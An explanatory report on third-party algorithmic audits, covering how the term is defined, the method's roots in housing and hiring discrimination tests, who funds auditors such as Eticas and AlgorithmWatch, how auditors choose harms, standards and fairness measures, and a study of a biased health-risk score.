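# Third-party algorithmic audits: how outside organisations test deployed systems for bias, error and harm

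## What a third-party audit is and where the practice comes from

A third-party algorithmic audit is an assessment of an automated system, already in use, by people who neither built it nor work for its owner. One such audit, from 2026, tested what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about abortion law in the United States. Danaé Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania compiled each state's law by type of procedure, week of pregnancy and exceptions such as sexual assault. The researchers then asked the chatbots questions that people might ask and checked thousands of answers against the compiled law. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with Metaxa, reports that the answers were right about 78% of the time on average across the fifty states. Accuracy ranged from 99% in Vermont, where the law restricts abortion little, to 44% in North Dakota,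 where it restricts abortion heavily.

Journalists, campaign groups, university researchers and non-profit organisations have run similar tests on hiring software, facial recognition, tenant screening, online advertising and the risk scores that judges see before sentencing. Most work without help from the system's owner. In a financial audit the company has to give the auditor its financial records, as Metaxa points out in the interview, whereas the auditor of an AI system usually has to infer from outside how the system works.

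People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, found it attached to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more tightly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Each part of that definition rules something out:

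- "Independent" means that whoever does the measuring works apart from the team that engineered the system. This is a low bar. A separate team inside the same company can clear it, so the definition takes in much more than third-party audits.
- The target has to be a specific, real system. A model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not qualify, though an open-source stand-in may. One audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio, for instance, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it.
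- The expectations may come from a law, a numerical threshold, a set of principles or the maker's own claims, but somebody has to state them, because the audit measures the distance between them and what the system does.
- Accountability means that the result should feed a judgement with consequences for the system or its owner. Papers that study fairness in the abstract, with no such judgement in view, fall outside.

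Birhane and colleagues applied these tests to the proceedings of computing conferences and related venues from 2018 to 2022 and counted 341 academic audit studies.

### Who counts as a third party

In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) sort audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party, or commissioned, audit, a paid contractor examines it. In a third-party audit, the organisation doing the audit has no contract with the company or agency it examines and takes no money from it.

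In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a convention in which a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Their example is Facebook's hiring of the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights. Under that convention, the unpaid work of journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as auditing, although Raji and colleagues credit it with some of the most important discoveries of bias and harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows the same convention and reserves the word "audit" for assessments with formal access to the system. Many other writers use these terms differently, so readers who rely on the label alone will sometimes be wrong about who paid for the work.

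The clash continues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for auditors who examine leading AI companies with deep access to non-public information. Companies that grant such access today typically do so under individually negotiated contracts. The paper proposes safeguards, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company to be explored urgently. But the auditor it describes is in a very different position from a newspaper that asks no one's permission. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that most audits called "third-party" now come from organisations paid by the audited body.

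Legislation adds to the confusion by using the word "independent". Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits by "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they work under contract with the platform, which often means the platform chooses and pays them.

| Source | A firm that the audited company hires and pays | Journalists or researchers with no contract |
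|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Second-party audit | Third-party audit |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal audit | External audit |
| Raji and colleagues | Third-party audit by convention, but internal oversight | External oversight; by convention not an audit |
| Brundage and colleagues | Third-party audit, given safeguards for independence | Third-party assessment, but not a frontier AI audit |

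It is safest to judge any audit report by who chose and paid the auditor and whether the company could withhold the findings, rather than by how the audit is labelled.

### From housing tests to online platforms

The audit method is older than the algorithmic systems it now tests. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers surveyed racial discrimination together, often with residents collecting the data. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to persuade mainly with information. By the 1960s fair-housing organisations were using the paired test, in which two testers with equivalent incomes and circumstances, one white and one Black, ask about the same home and record how the agent treats them. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the technique nationally, with about 300 white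 and 300 Black testers shopping in matched pairs for advertised housing in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reported clear discrimination in both sales and rentals.

The 2012 edition included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains how the researchers accounted for chance, since two visits to the same agent can differ for reasons unrelated to race. They calculated a gross measure, the share of tests in which the white tester did better, and a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. They relied more on the net measure, while accepting that it can understate discrimination. Outright refusals had become rare, but white testers were still 9 percentage points more likely than Black testers to be told about more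 flats, and Black buyers were told about 17% fewer homes than white buyers.

Studies that use human testers cannot assign race at random, and the testers usually know what the study is looking for, so their expectations may affect the result. Studies that use invented applicants on paper avoid these problems. Between July 2001 and January 2002, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, and assigned each CV a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name at random. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* (2003) reports that it took about 10 CVs to get one callback with a white-sounding name and about 15 with an African-American-sounding name. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by roughly as much as eight more years of experience.

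The CV experiment gave researchers more control but covered less of the hiring process, because it stopped at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and in them substantial further discrimination appeared after the callback. An audit of CV-screening software likewise cannot detect discrimination in the interview or the final choice.

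Researchers can test software for bias by swapping names, as they do with employers. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertising was 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside a Black-sounding name than beside a white-sounding one. Penn HCI, the human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, places this result at the start of AI auditing in its course slides. In 2014 Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed the "algorithm audit" as a general method for studying online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*.

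"Auditing Algorithms" (2014) opens with SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later offered to travel agents across the country. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking in American's favour. Competitors and travel agents spotted the pattern, and investigations followed. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ruled that anyone who asked could have the ranking criteria and their weights.

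Sandvig and colleagues saw that moving the audit from landlords to platforms would change its character. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across a market, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit names its target, and the target may have most of the market and a large legal department. The authors expected such work to look more like investigative reporting than like a survey, and to meet organised opposition. They set out five designs:

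1. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
2. For a non-invasive user audit they ask users what they did and saw on the platform, or collect records that users agree to share.
3. A scraping audit uses a script that sends the platform repeated queries and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres on Netflix this way.
4. In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users, and the researchers control how those users differ.
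5. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people, whether paid or volunteer.

"Auditing Algorithms" expresses doubts about the code audit, despite the SABRE case. A modern ranking system has no line of code that tells it to discriminate, and its behaviour depends on the data as much as on the code. User and scraping audits can reveal a pattern but struggle to establish its cause, since the researcher assigns nothing at random. Sock-puppet audits, which use false accounts, restore the control of the CV experiment. The paper nonetheless prefers crowdsourcing, largely because, on its reading of US computer-crime law in 2014, automated scraping and false accounts might break the law, while paying people to use the platform probably would not. It also acknowledges that it stretches the word "audit", since an audit study in social science is always an experiment and several of its five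 designs are not.

The same circle of researchers has since restated the method. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) reused the 2014 paper's title and covered the method at greater length. The current version is *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026), a short open-access book from MIT Press whose eleven authors include Sandvig, Metaxa and Karrie Karahalios, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper. The ESC Center at the University of Michigan commissioned the book. According to the center's *Auditing AI Book Released*, other support came from sources including a MacArthur Foundation grant and a technology-ethics laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame. The book defines an AI audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system, but does not specify who does the evaluating.

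The book is written for people who buy, use or regulate such systems rather than for specialists. Its early examples include SABRE and a proposed formula for ranking patients for kidney transplants. According to HASTAC's review, *Auditing AI* (2026), auditors of the formula measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, which forced an argument about who should come first. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, is less sure that the examples support the book's optimism. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. The US Justice Department did not reach a settlement with Facebook until 2022. The company paid about $115,000, though it also had to drop the feature and accept regular independent audits. Guillaud concludes that audits are slow and rarely cost a company much, but that nobody has yet found anything better.

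### The four stages, and what the auditor can see

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: identifying the harm, naming the standard, analysing performance and communicating the results. In the abortion-law audit, the harm was that someone might act on wrong legal information, and the standard was the compiled state law. The auditors scored thousands of answers against that standard. To communicate the results, they presented the study at a research conference and combined its error rates with national figures on pregnancies by state and week to estimate how many people could be affected. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that more than 1.3 million pregnant people could be getting incorrect information at any given time.

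The four stages condense a seven-stage scheme from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued 390 auditing tools and reported interviews with 35 practitioners. The paper found plenty of software for the middle of the process, but far fewer tools for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change. Many auditors had built their own tools. There is also no settled audit procedure. In an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, which the paper cites, only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

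How deeply an auditor can analyse a system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose the inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, follow the values it computes on the way to an answer, and train it further to see what changes. Grey-box access lies in between. An auditor might see, for example, the probability that a language model gave to each possible next word.

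Contextual access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers documentation, source code, training data, details of how the owner uses the system, and the results of the owner's own tests. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews and governance records. Contextual access is separate from white-box access, because an auditor who has every weight but no documents still cannot check how the developer chose the training data. An auditor may also have a full set of documents without ever having run the model.

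The abortion-law audit examined only outputs, so it could show that the answers were worse for North Dakota than for Vermont, but not whether the cause was the training text, the model or a filter between the model and the user. Most outside assessments of leading AI systems have the same limitation because, as Brundage and colleagues report, they rely on public information and publicly available products.

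## Who carries out audits and who pays for them

The newsrooms, campaign and rights groups, universities and specialist audit bodies that carry out audits differ in how long they can keep investigating a subject. Who funds them affects what they can see and what they can publish.

### Kinds of auditor

Some of the best-known audits came from newsrooms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) listed the non-profit newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup (now part of CalMatters, a Californian non-profit newsroom), together with the Associated Press, among those that regularly audited AI systems without a contract. One journalist told the researchers that their newsroom shares its full method, data and code with the company it audits, because the company has the strongest motive to find a mistake.

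Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, observe that journalists and academics soon move on to other subjects because their jobs reward it. Funding can also influence which subjects a newsroom investigates. Lighthouse Reports' *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) describes the investigative newsroom as an independent charity foundation in the Netherlands. According to its website, private foundations provide 89% of its funding, and it refuses donors whose conditions would restrict its journalism. But Lighthouse Reports (2024) disclosed that only about a third of its revenue was core support. The rest came from project grants, contracts and fees from media partners. A newsroom in that position may struggle to pursue a subject that no project funder wants to support, even if funders never see its drafts.

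Campaign and rights groups use audits to support demands for change. AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes a test of election chatbots that collected 598,717 responses. It also describes testimony to the German parliament in favour of a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. A group like this can keep pressing for change after it publishes, but a company can more easily dismiss its findings as campaigning. AI Forensics, which Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul founded in 2021, grew out of an Italian activist project. Its *About Us* page says it relies on scraping, sock puppets and data donation, in which users hand over records of what a platform showed them. Its *Our Work* page says it focuses on elections partly because they are central to EU platform and AI law, which makes the findings useful in policy debates.

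Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab focuses on governments' use of algorithms, such as systems that score welfare claimants for fraud. Amnesty's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* combines technical tests with testimony from affected people and judges both against international human rights law, which already binds states. The toolkit warns that an investigation can take years and still fail. It advises international organisations to check first whether a local group is better placed to do the work.

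Academic audits are numerous, and most are peer-reviewed. However, Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits seldom led to a recall, a redesign or a new rule. Coverage is also uneven. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a review of platform audits in which 84% of the studies used Western samples.

Some organisations specialise in auditing. Cathy O'Neil runs ORCAA, a consultancy that works for clients. A data scientist and a philosopher set up Algorithm Audit, a foundation in the Netherlands. According to SIDN's *Fair algorithms*, the foundation builds tools for detecting bias, has carried out an audit at the Dutch student-finance agency DUO and is working on projects for the Council of Europe. Eticas, which began in Barcelona, has a company and a foundation.

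| Organisation | Legal form | Main funding | Usual method | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse Reports | Dutch charitable foundation | Private foundations | Investigations with partner newsrooms | Varies by project |
| AlgorithmWatch | German non-profit limited company | Grants | Large-scale automated queries, data-access requests | Chatbots and online platforms |
| AI Forensics | European non-profit | Foundations, plus European Commission contracts | Scraping, sock puppets, data donation | Recommender systems and chatbots, mostly around elections |
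| Algorithm Audit | Dutch foundation | Grants, including from the SIDN Fund | Bias tests, reviews of how an algorithm was developed | Public bodies |
| Eticas | Company and US non-profit foundation | Client fees, grants and donations | Commissioned audits, and outside audits with affected groups | Public-sector scoring, platforms, ride-hailing apps |
| ORCAA (as of 2022) | Company | Client fees | Document review and interviews | Hiring software |

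### Grants, public contracts and client fees

An auditor funded by grants depends little on the companies it tests. Grants made up about 88% of AlgorithmWatch's income in 2024. In its accounts for 2025, AlgorithmWatch (2026) reports €1,928,000 in grants and subsidies and €2,000 in fees for lecturing and studies. Readers can check such figures because AlgorithmWatch has joined a voluntary disclosure scheme, described in its *Transparency & Governance reporting*.

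Auditors that rely on grants depend on their donors, and some share the same ones, so a change of priorities at one fund could affect several auditors at once. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations, and its *Annual report 2025* reports 17 funding partners and 60 supported organisations in 27 countries. AI Forensics lists the fund among its partners. The fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) includes work on welfare profiling in Rotterdam, with a link to Algorithm Audit, among the results of its support. The SIDN Fund, a Dutch donor, backs Algorithm Audit and is also on AI Forensics' list of partners.

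Public contracts can make an auditor's income steadier. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2024* records that its budget grew by nearly 50% that year and that, with partners, it won two European Commission contracts to supply evidence for enforcing the Digital Services Act. AI Forensics expects the contracts to bring financial stability for three years. The platforms pay nothing under these contracts, so AI Forensics is still a third party to them. But because the Commission is now its client, AI Forensics is poorly placed to judge how well the Commission enforces the law, and it may gradually choose subjects closer to the Commission's priorities.

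Auditors' reliance on client fees conflicts most with publishing results. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did. When ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, HireVue released the final report only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. University researchers who audited another hiring company, pymetrics, published their full method and results. But pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so many academics objected when the company marketed it as a third-party audit.

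Clients are supposed to provide access in return for these limits. The 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is the main source of numbers on whether they do. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, interviewed leading figures in at most ten sessions, and received 152 survey replies. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 said they had worked as first parties, 16 as second parties and 11 as third parties. No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups are too small for the difference between 58% and 50% to be meaningful, but the figures suggest that a contract often fails to secure enough access.

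In the same survey, the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their findings. Auditors named companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of the work as the biggest barriers. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation never made.

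Of all respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits and 82% wanted it to require some disclosure of results. Formal accreditation of auditors was near the bottom of their priorities. The sample was heavily American, with 90 replies from the United States and one each from Africa, Asia and South America. In 2022, three-quarters of respondents said that audits were barely regulated or not regulated at all. Audits have since become compulsory for at least large platforms in the EU and hiring software in New York City.

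### Eticas: a company and a foundation

Eticas does both paid and unpaid audits. Gemma Galdon Clavell founded it in 2012, and its non-profit arm, Eticas Foundation, dates from 2023, according to the foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*. The company, Eticas.ai, audits systems for public and private clients. The foundation publishes research and audits systems together with affected communities. It accepts tax-deductible donations in the United States, according to its *Public-Interest Audits*. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a cycle in which paid work produces methods and experience, and the foundation makes them public.

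The benefit is plausible, since few people in the field have much practice. But readers can't tell who paid for a report from the name "Eticas" on it. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. No ride-hailing company commissioned Eticas's audit of Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain.

Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to 'adversarial' algorithmic auditing* reports that Eticas worked with two taxi-sector organisations on its audit of ride-hailing apps. They knew the trade well, but they also had a stake in the result because taxis compete with the apps. Cabify rejected the finding that the apps' pricing algorithms appeared to collude on some routes. The partnership does not refute that finding, but it shows that an auditor can take no money from the company it audits and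 still work with an interested party.

Eticas usually contacts companies before an audit. Its head of marketing told Computer Weekly that most do not reply, and that none had ever responded to a published audit by opening its code for an internal one. The Eticas group sells internal audits, so it has a commercial interest in getting companies to agree to them. Readers of an Eticas report should therefore check which arm did the work, who paid for it, and whether Eticas has sold or offered services to the audited organisation.

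### Accountancy firms and standards

Once a law requires audits every year, somebody has to supply them on that scale. Terzis and colleagues sketch three possible futures. In one, the Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) absorb the specialists and make algorithm audits another of their services. In another, start-ups develop their own methods but depend on venture capital and on keeping clients. In the last, universities and non-profits set the methods, with funding that does not depend on the organisations they audit. The authors see the law and the market pulling towards the accountants, for several reasons:

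- The Big Four already serve nearly all large companies, including 497 of the S&P 500 in 2017, and have long experience of turning legislation into business. Founders of two of the firms helped to write a British railway law of 1868 that required a form of accounting in which their firms specialised.
- A late addition to the EU's rules on platform audits states that conflict-of-interest provisions should not exclude a firm because it already audits the platform's accounts.
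- The rules ask for a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing that suits standard, repeatable procedures. Harm to democratic debate is hard to assess that way, and the law lets auditors leave out what they cannot audit if they explain why.
- The platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. As auditor and platform adjust them year after year, the benchmarks may harden into a standard that outsiders had little part in setting.
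- A lead auditor can subcontract technical work, but a small specialist that hopes for the next contract has a reason to soften bad news.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics made a similar case to the European Commission. In *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch adds that the big firms often lack expertise in human rights. It also asks for non-profit auditors to receive funding that does not depend on the platforms. Both groups could expect to benefit from such funding.

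There is still a good case for professional auditors. Checking every large platform every year takes permanent staff and access to internal systems, which newsrooms and university departments seldom have. Terzis and colleagues themselves doubt that research-led audits, as now organised, can become more than occasional projects. They also warn that if auditors use different benchmarks, platforms may pick the auditor with the easiest ones, which supports having common standards. Professional rules can also make auditors answerable. EU rules, for example, require the audit report to name the responsible staff and include the contract with the platform.

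Standards help most when they govern evidence, conflicts of interest and disclosure, and less when they certify something easier to check than harm. For example, Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's processes and documents, not the behaviour of the systems it uses.

Accounting firms have not yet displaced specialist firms. A UK government study that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024, of which 84 specialised in it. But these figures do not show which firms win the largest contracts.

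### How many audits the Global South has had

Audits appear to be much less common outside Europe and North America. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for second- and third-party audits of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They estimated that there were fewer than twenty in the past decade, or roughly ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

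Eight of the cases in the paper are clearly audits. Eticas carried out three, on Robot Laura, a national child-welfare risk model and a national job-matching system, but the reports on the last two were not released. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. A court ordered technical examinations of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Academics in India ran the other three, on commercial face and speech recognition. The paper found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

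The paper's total depends heavily on what it excludes. It leaves out more than a dozen assessments of public-sector models by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, and thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas made in Africa and Asia with the German development agency GIZ. Including both groups would take the total past thirty. The count also excludes investigative journalism, which produced some of the most famous audits in the United States. The paper gives no count for the Global North under the same rules, so it doesn't show how much wider the gap is in the South, but even thirty-odd cases would be very few compared with the hundreds of known systems.

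Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the root problem is funding, not capacity, because skills develop where somebody pays for them. Every Eticas project in these regions happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. The thirteen assessments needed only small teams and modest budgets, yet each found risks that the developers could act on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that $350–600 million a year goes to AI in international development, mostly through about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

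Their own cases only partly fit this argument. Amnesty International had the resources to audit Samagra Vedika, a record-matching system used for welfare in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it. The child-welfare audit had funding, skilled auditors and data on 3.9 million children. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions behind it never published it. In Buenos Aires, litigation by civil-society groups opened the facial recognition system to examination. This showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

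Skill is harder to separate from money than the paper suggests. According to the paper, Eticas can do such projects cheaply because it has already done several hundred audits and assessments. A new local team would not start with that experience. The paper also describes weak institutions as the hardest constraint its authors meet, mostly meaning that states have limited ability to act, for instance to get a landslide warning from a dashboard to a village. That limits what an audit can achieve more than it explains why there are so few audits.

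The authors have an interest in the answer, since Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose both facts. Their claim about funding is weaker than their practical proposal that funders require independent evaluation and secure publication by contract before anyone knows the findings. A funder with that leverage could remove the obstacles that stopped Amnesty's audit and kept the child-welfare report from the public. Without such conditions, more money could pay for more reports that are never made public.

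## Choosing the system, the harm and the standard

Most audits start from a concern too vague to test. For example, a charity may hear the same complaint from several clients, or a journalist may suspect that a score disadvantages one neighbourhood. Before collecting data, the auditor has to turn the concern into what Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* calls a "clearly formulated, verifiable proposition". That means naming the system, the people it affects, the decision, the harm, and the finding that would count against the suspicion.

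### From a complaint to a question

One of the guide's cases is VioGén, which Spanish authorities use to rate the danger facing victims of gender-based violence and to set their protection. A suspicion that VioGén underrates the danger could become a testable question like this:

| Part of the question | Example for VioGén |
|---|---|
| System | The risk rating |
| Affected group | Women who report violence by a partner |
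| Decision | The level of protection that each woman gets |
| Harm | A woman in serious danger gets a low rating and too little protection |
| Finding against the suspicion | Nearly all the women whose partners later killed them had high ratings |

An auditor may have to narrow the question to fit the available evidence. Eticas could not obtain the VioGén database, but it found a public record of homicide victims that included women killed by their partners. Such a record can reveal danger that the system missed, but not how often a low rating was correct, because most women with low ratings are not in it. Eticas also worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a civil-society group that interviewed women who had suffered violence.

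Auditors can easily leave out the last row of the table. An auditor who compares many groups on many measures will probably find a gap somewhere by chance. The guide suggests that auditors who find no bias should ask how to refine their method. That is reasonable if the method was weak, but refining it only after reassuring results makes a false alarm more likely. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what would count against their suspicion.

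Auditors also need to consider which groups to test. When Eticas looked at facial recognition in insurance, it found existing evidence of bias against women and people of colour, but no tests on people with visible disabilities. Amnesty International advises involving affected people from the start, including when deciding what the audit should change. If they want an agency to stop using a system, evidence that the system breaks the law may help them more than a precise error rate.

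### Where the system begins and ends

An auditor can test the model alone, the tool built around it, or the whole process, including the staff who act on its output. In a ride-hailing app, for example, a model may predict demand while other software uses the prediction to set fares. Testing only the demand model wouldn't settle a complaint about fares, because the complaint is about the whole tool.

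Auditing only the model makes it easier to find the cause of a problem, but auditing the whole process, including what staff do, better reflects what happens to people. Owners can exploit either choice by answering a finding about the model with the claim that staff make the final decision, or by blaming the staff for a finding about the whole process.

The parts of a system can also behave differently in combination. For *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave five language models 120 real emergency-department cases, changing only the patient's stated race. The models first answered independently, then in teams that discussed each case under four arrangements. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the teams on average gave Black patients more urgent priority than otherwise identical white patients, as the models had done independently. The average gaps were small,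 at most about 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. But for every model, at least one arrangement produced a gap as large as or larger than when the model answered independently, and that arrangement differed from model to model. Testing each model separately would have detected this bias but could not have predicted its size in a team. Wang and colleagues recommend running the complete system once for each version of the patient and comparing the final decisions.

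### What to measure the system against

The standard can be a law. US discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whatever the intention. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US enforcement actions. In one, which was settled, tenants alleged that SafeRent's screening program had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Chien and colleagues warn that common fairness measures often don't match the legal tests. Under the best-known measure, the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of another group's, but the agency that issued the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A case may also depend on whether an equally accurate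 but less discriminatory algorithm was available, which selection rates alone cannot show.

Auditors can test a system against its owner's own claims. A company can hardly object to a standard it set itself. However, a claim that a product is "fair" can't be tested until somebody defines the word, and a modest claim is easy to meet.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of possible sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. An auditor needs a comparison to call such rates unacceptable, such as how many cases doctors catch without the alerts.

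An auditor who judges a system against a norm its owner never agreed to has to anticipate objections to that norm. Wang and colleagues assumed that changing a patient's stated race should not change the patient's priority. Sex can matter clinically, so for that comparison they used only 118 cases in which they judged that it made no difference.

### Three measures of fairness

A confusion matrix counts a system's decisions against the truth. Suppose that a system selects patients for extra care from two groups of 100 people:

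| | Needs care, selected | Needs care, not selected | Doesn't need care, selected | Doesn't need care, not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 10 | 6 | 54 |
| Group B | 15 | 5 | 8 | 72 |

**Equal selection rates**, also called statistical parity, require the system to select the same share of each group. Here it selects 36% of group A and 23% of group B, an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.64. This measure captures unequal access to a benefit, or unequal exposure to a burden such as a fraud investigation. It does not adjust for need, which is twice as common in group A. Equal rates can also conceal unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out.

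A system has **equal error rates**, also called equalized odds, when its false negative rate and its false positive rate are each the same across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people needing care whom the system misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people not needing care whom it selects. Here the rates are 25% and 10% in both groups, so the system is fair by this measure. False negatives matter most when selection brings help, and false positives when it brings suspicion or punishment.

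**Calibration** requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. If R is the score and Y the outcome it should predict, the condition is E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]. For a yes-or-no selection, the nearest equivalent is the share of selected people who need care. That share is 83% in group A and 65% in group B, so a nurse who treats every selection alike will overestimate need in group B. When a score is miscalibrated, people with equal needs may get unequal help.

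The example passes one test and fails two. When need differs between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot pass all three. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, arose from this conflict. The auditor therefore has to choose the measure that fits the harm, preferably before seeing the results.

Error rates and calibration also depend on a reliable record of who needed care. *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) warns that when researchers compute fairness measures from whatever data is convenient, biases in data entry or labelling distort the measures.

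### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They worked with the hospital but had no contact with the score's maker until they had finished. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

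The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The authors suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. Because the score was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health,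 an auditor who tested it only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

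The 46.5% describes a selection with no health gap at the cut-off and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

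The study also examined what doctors did with the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. The hospital therefore could not rely on its doctors to correct the score.

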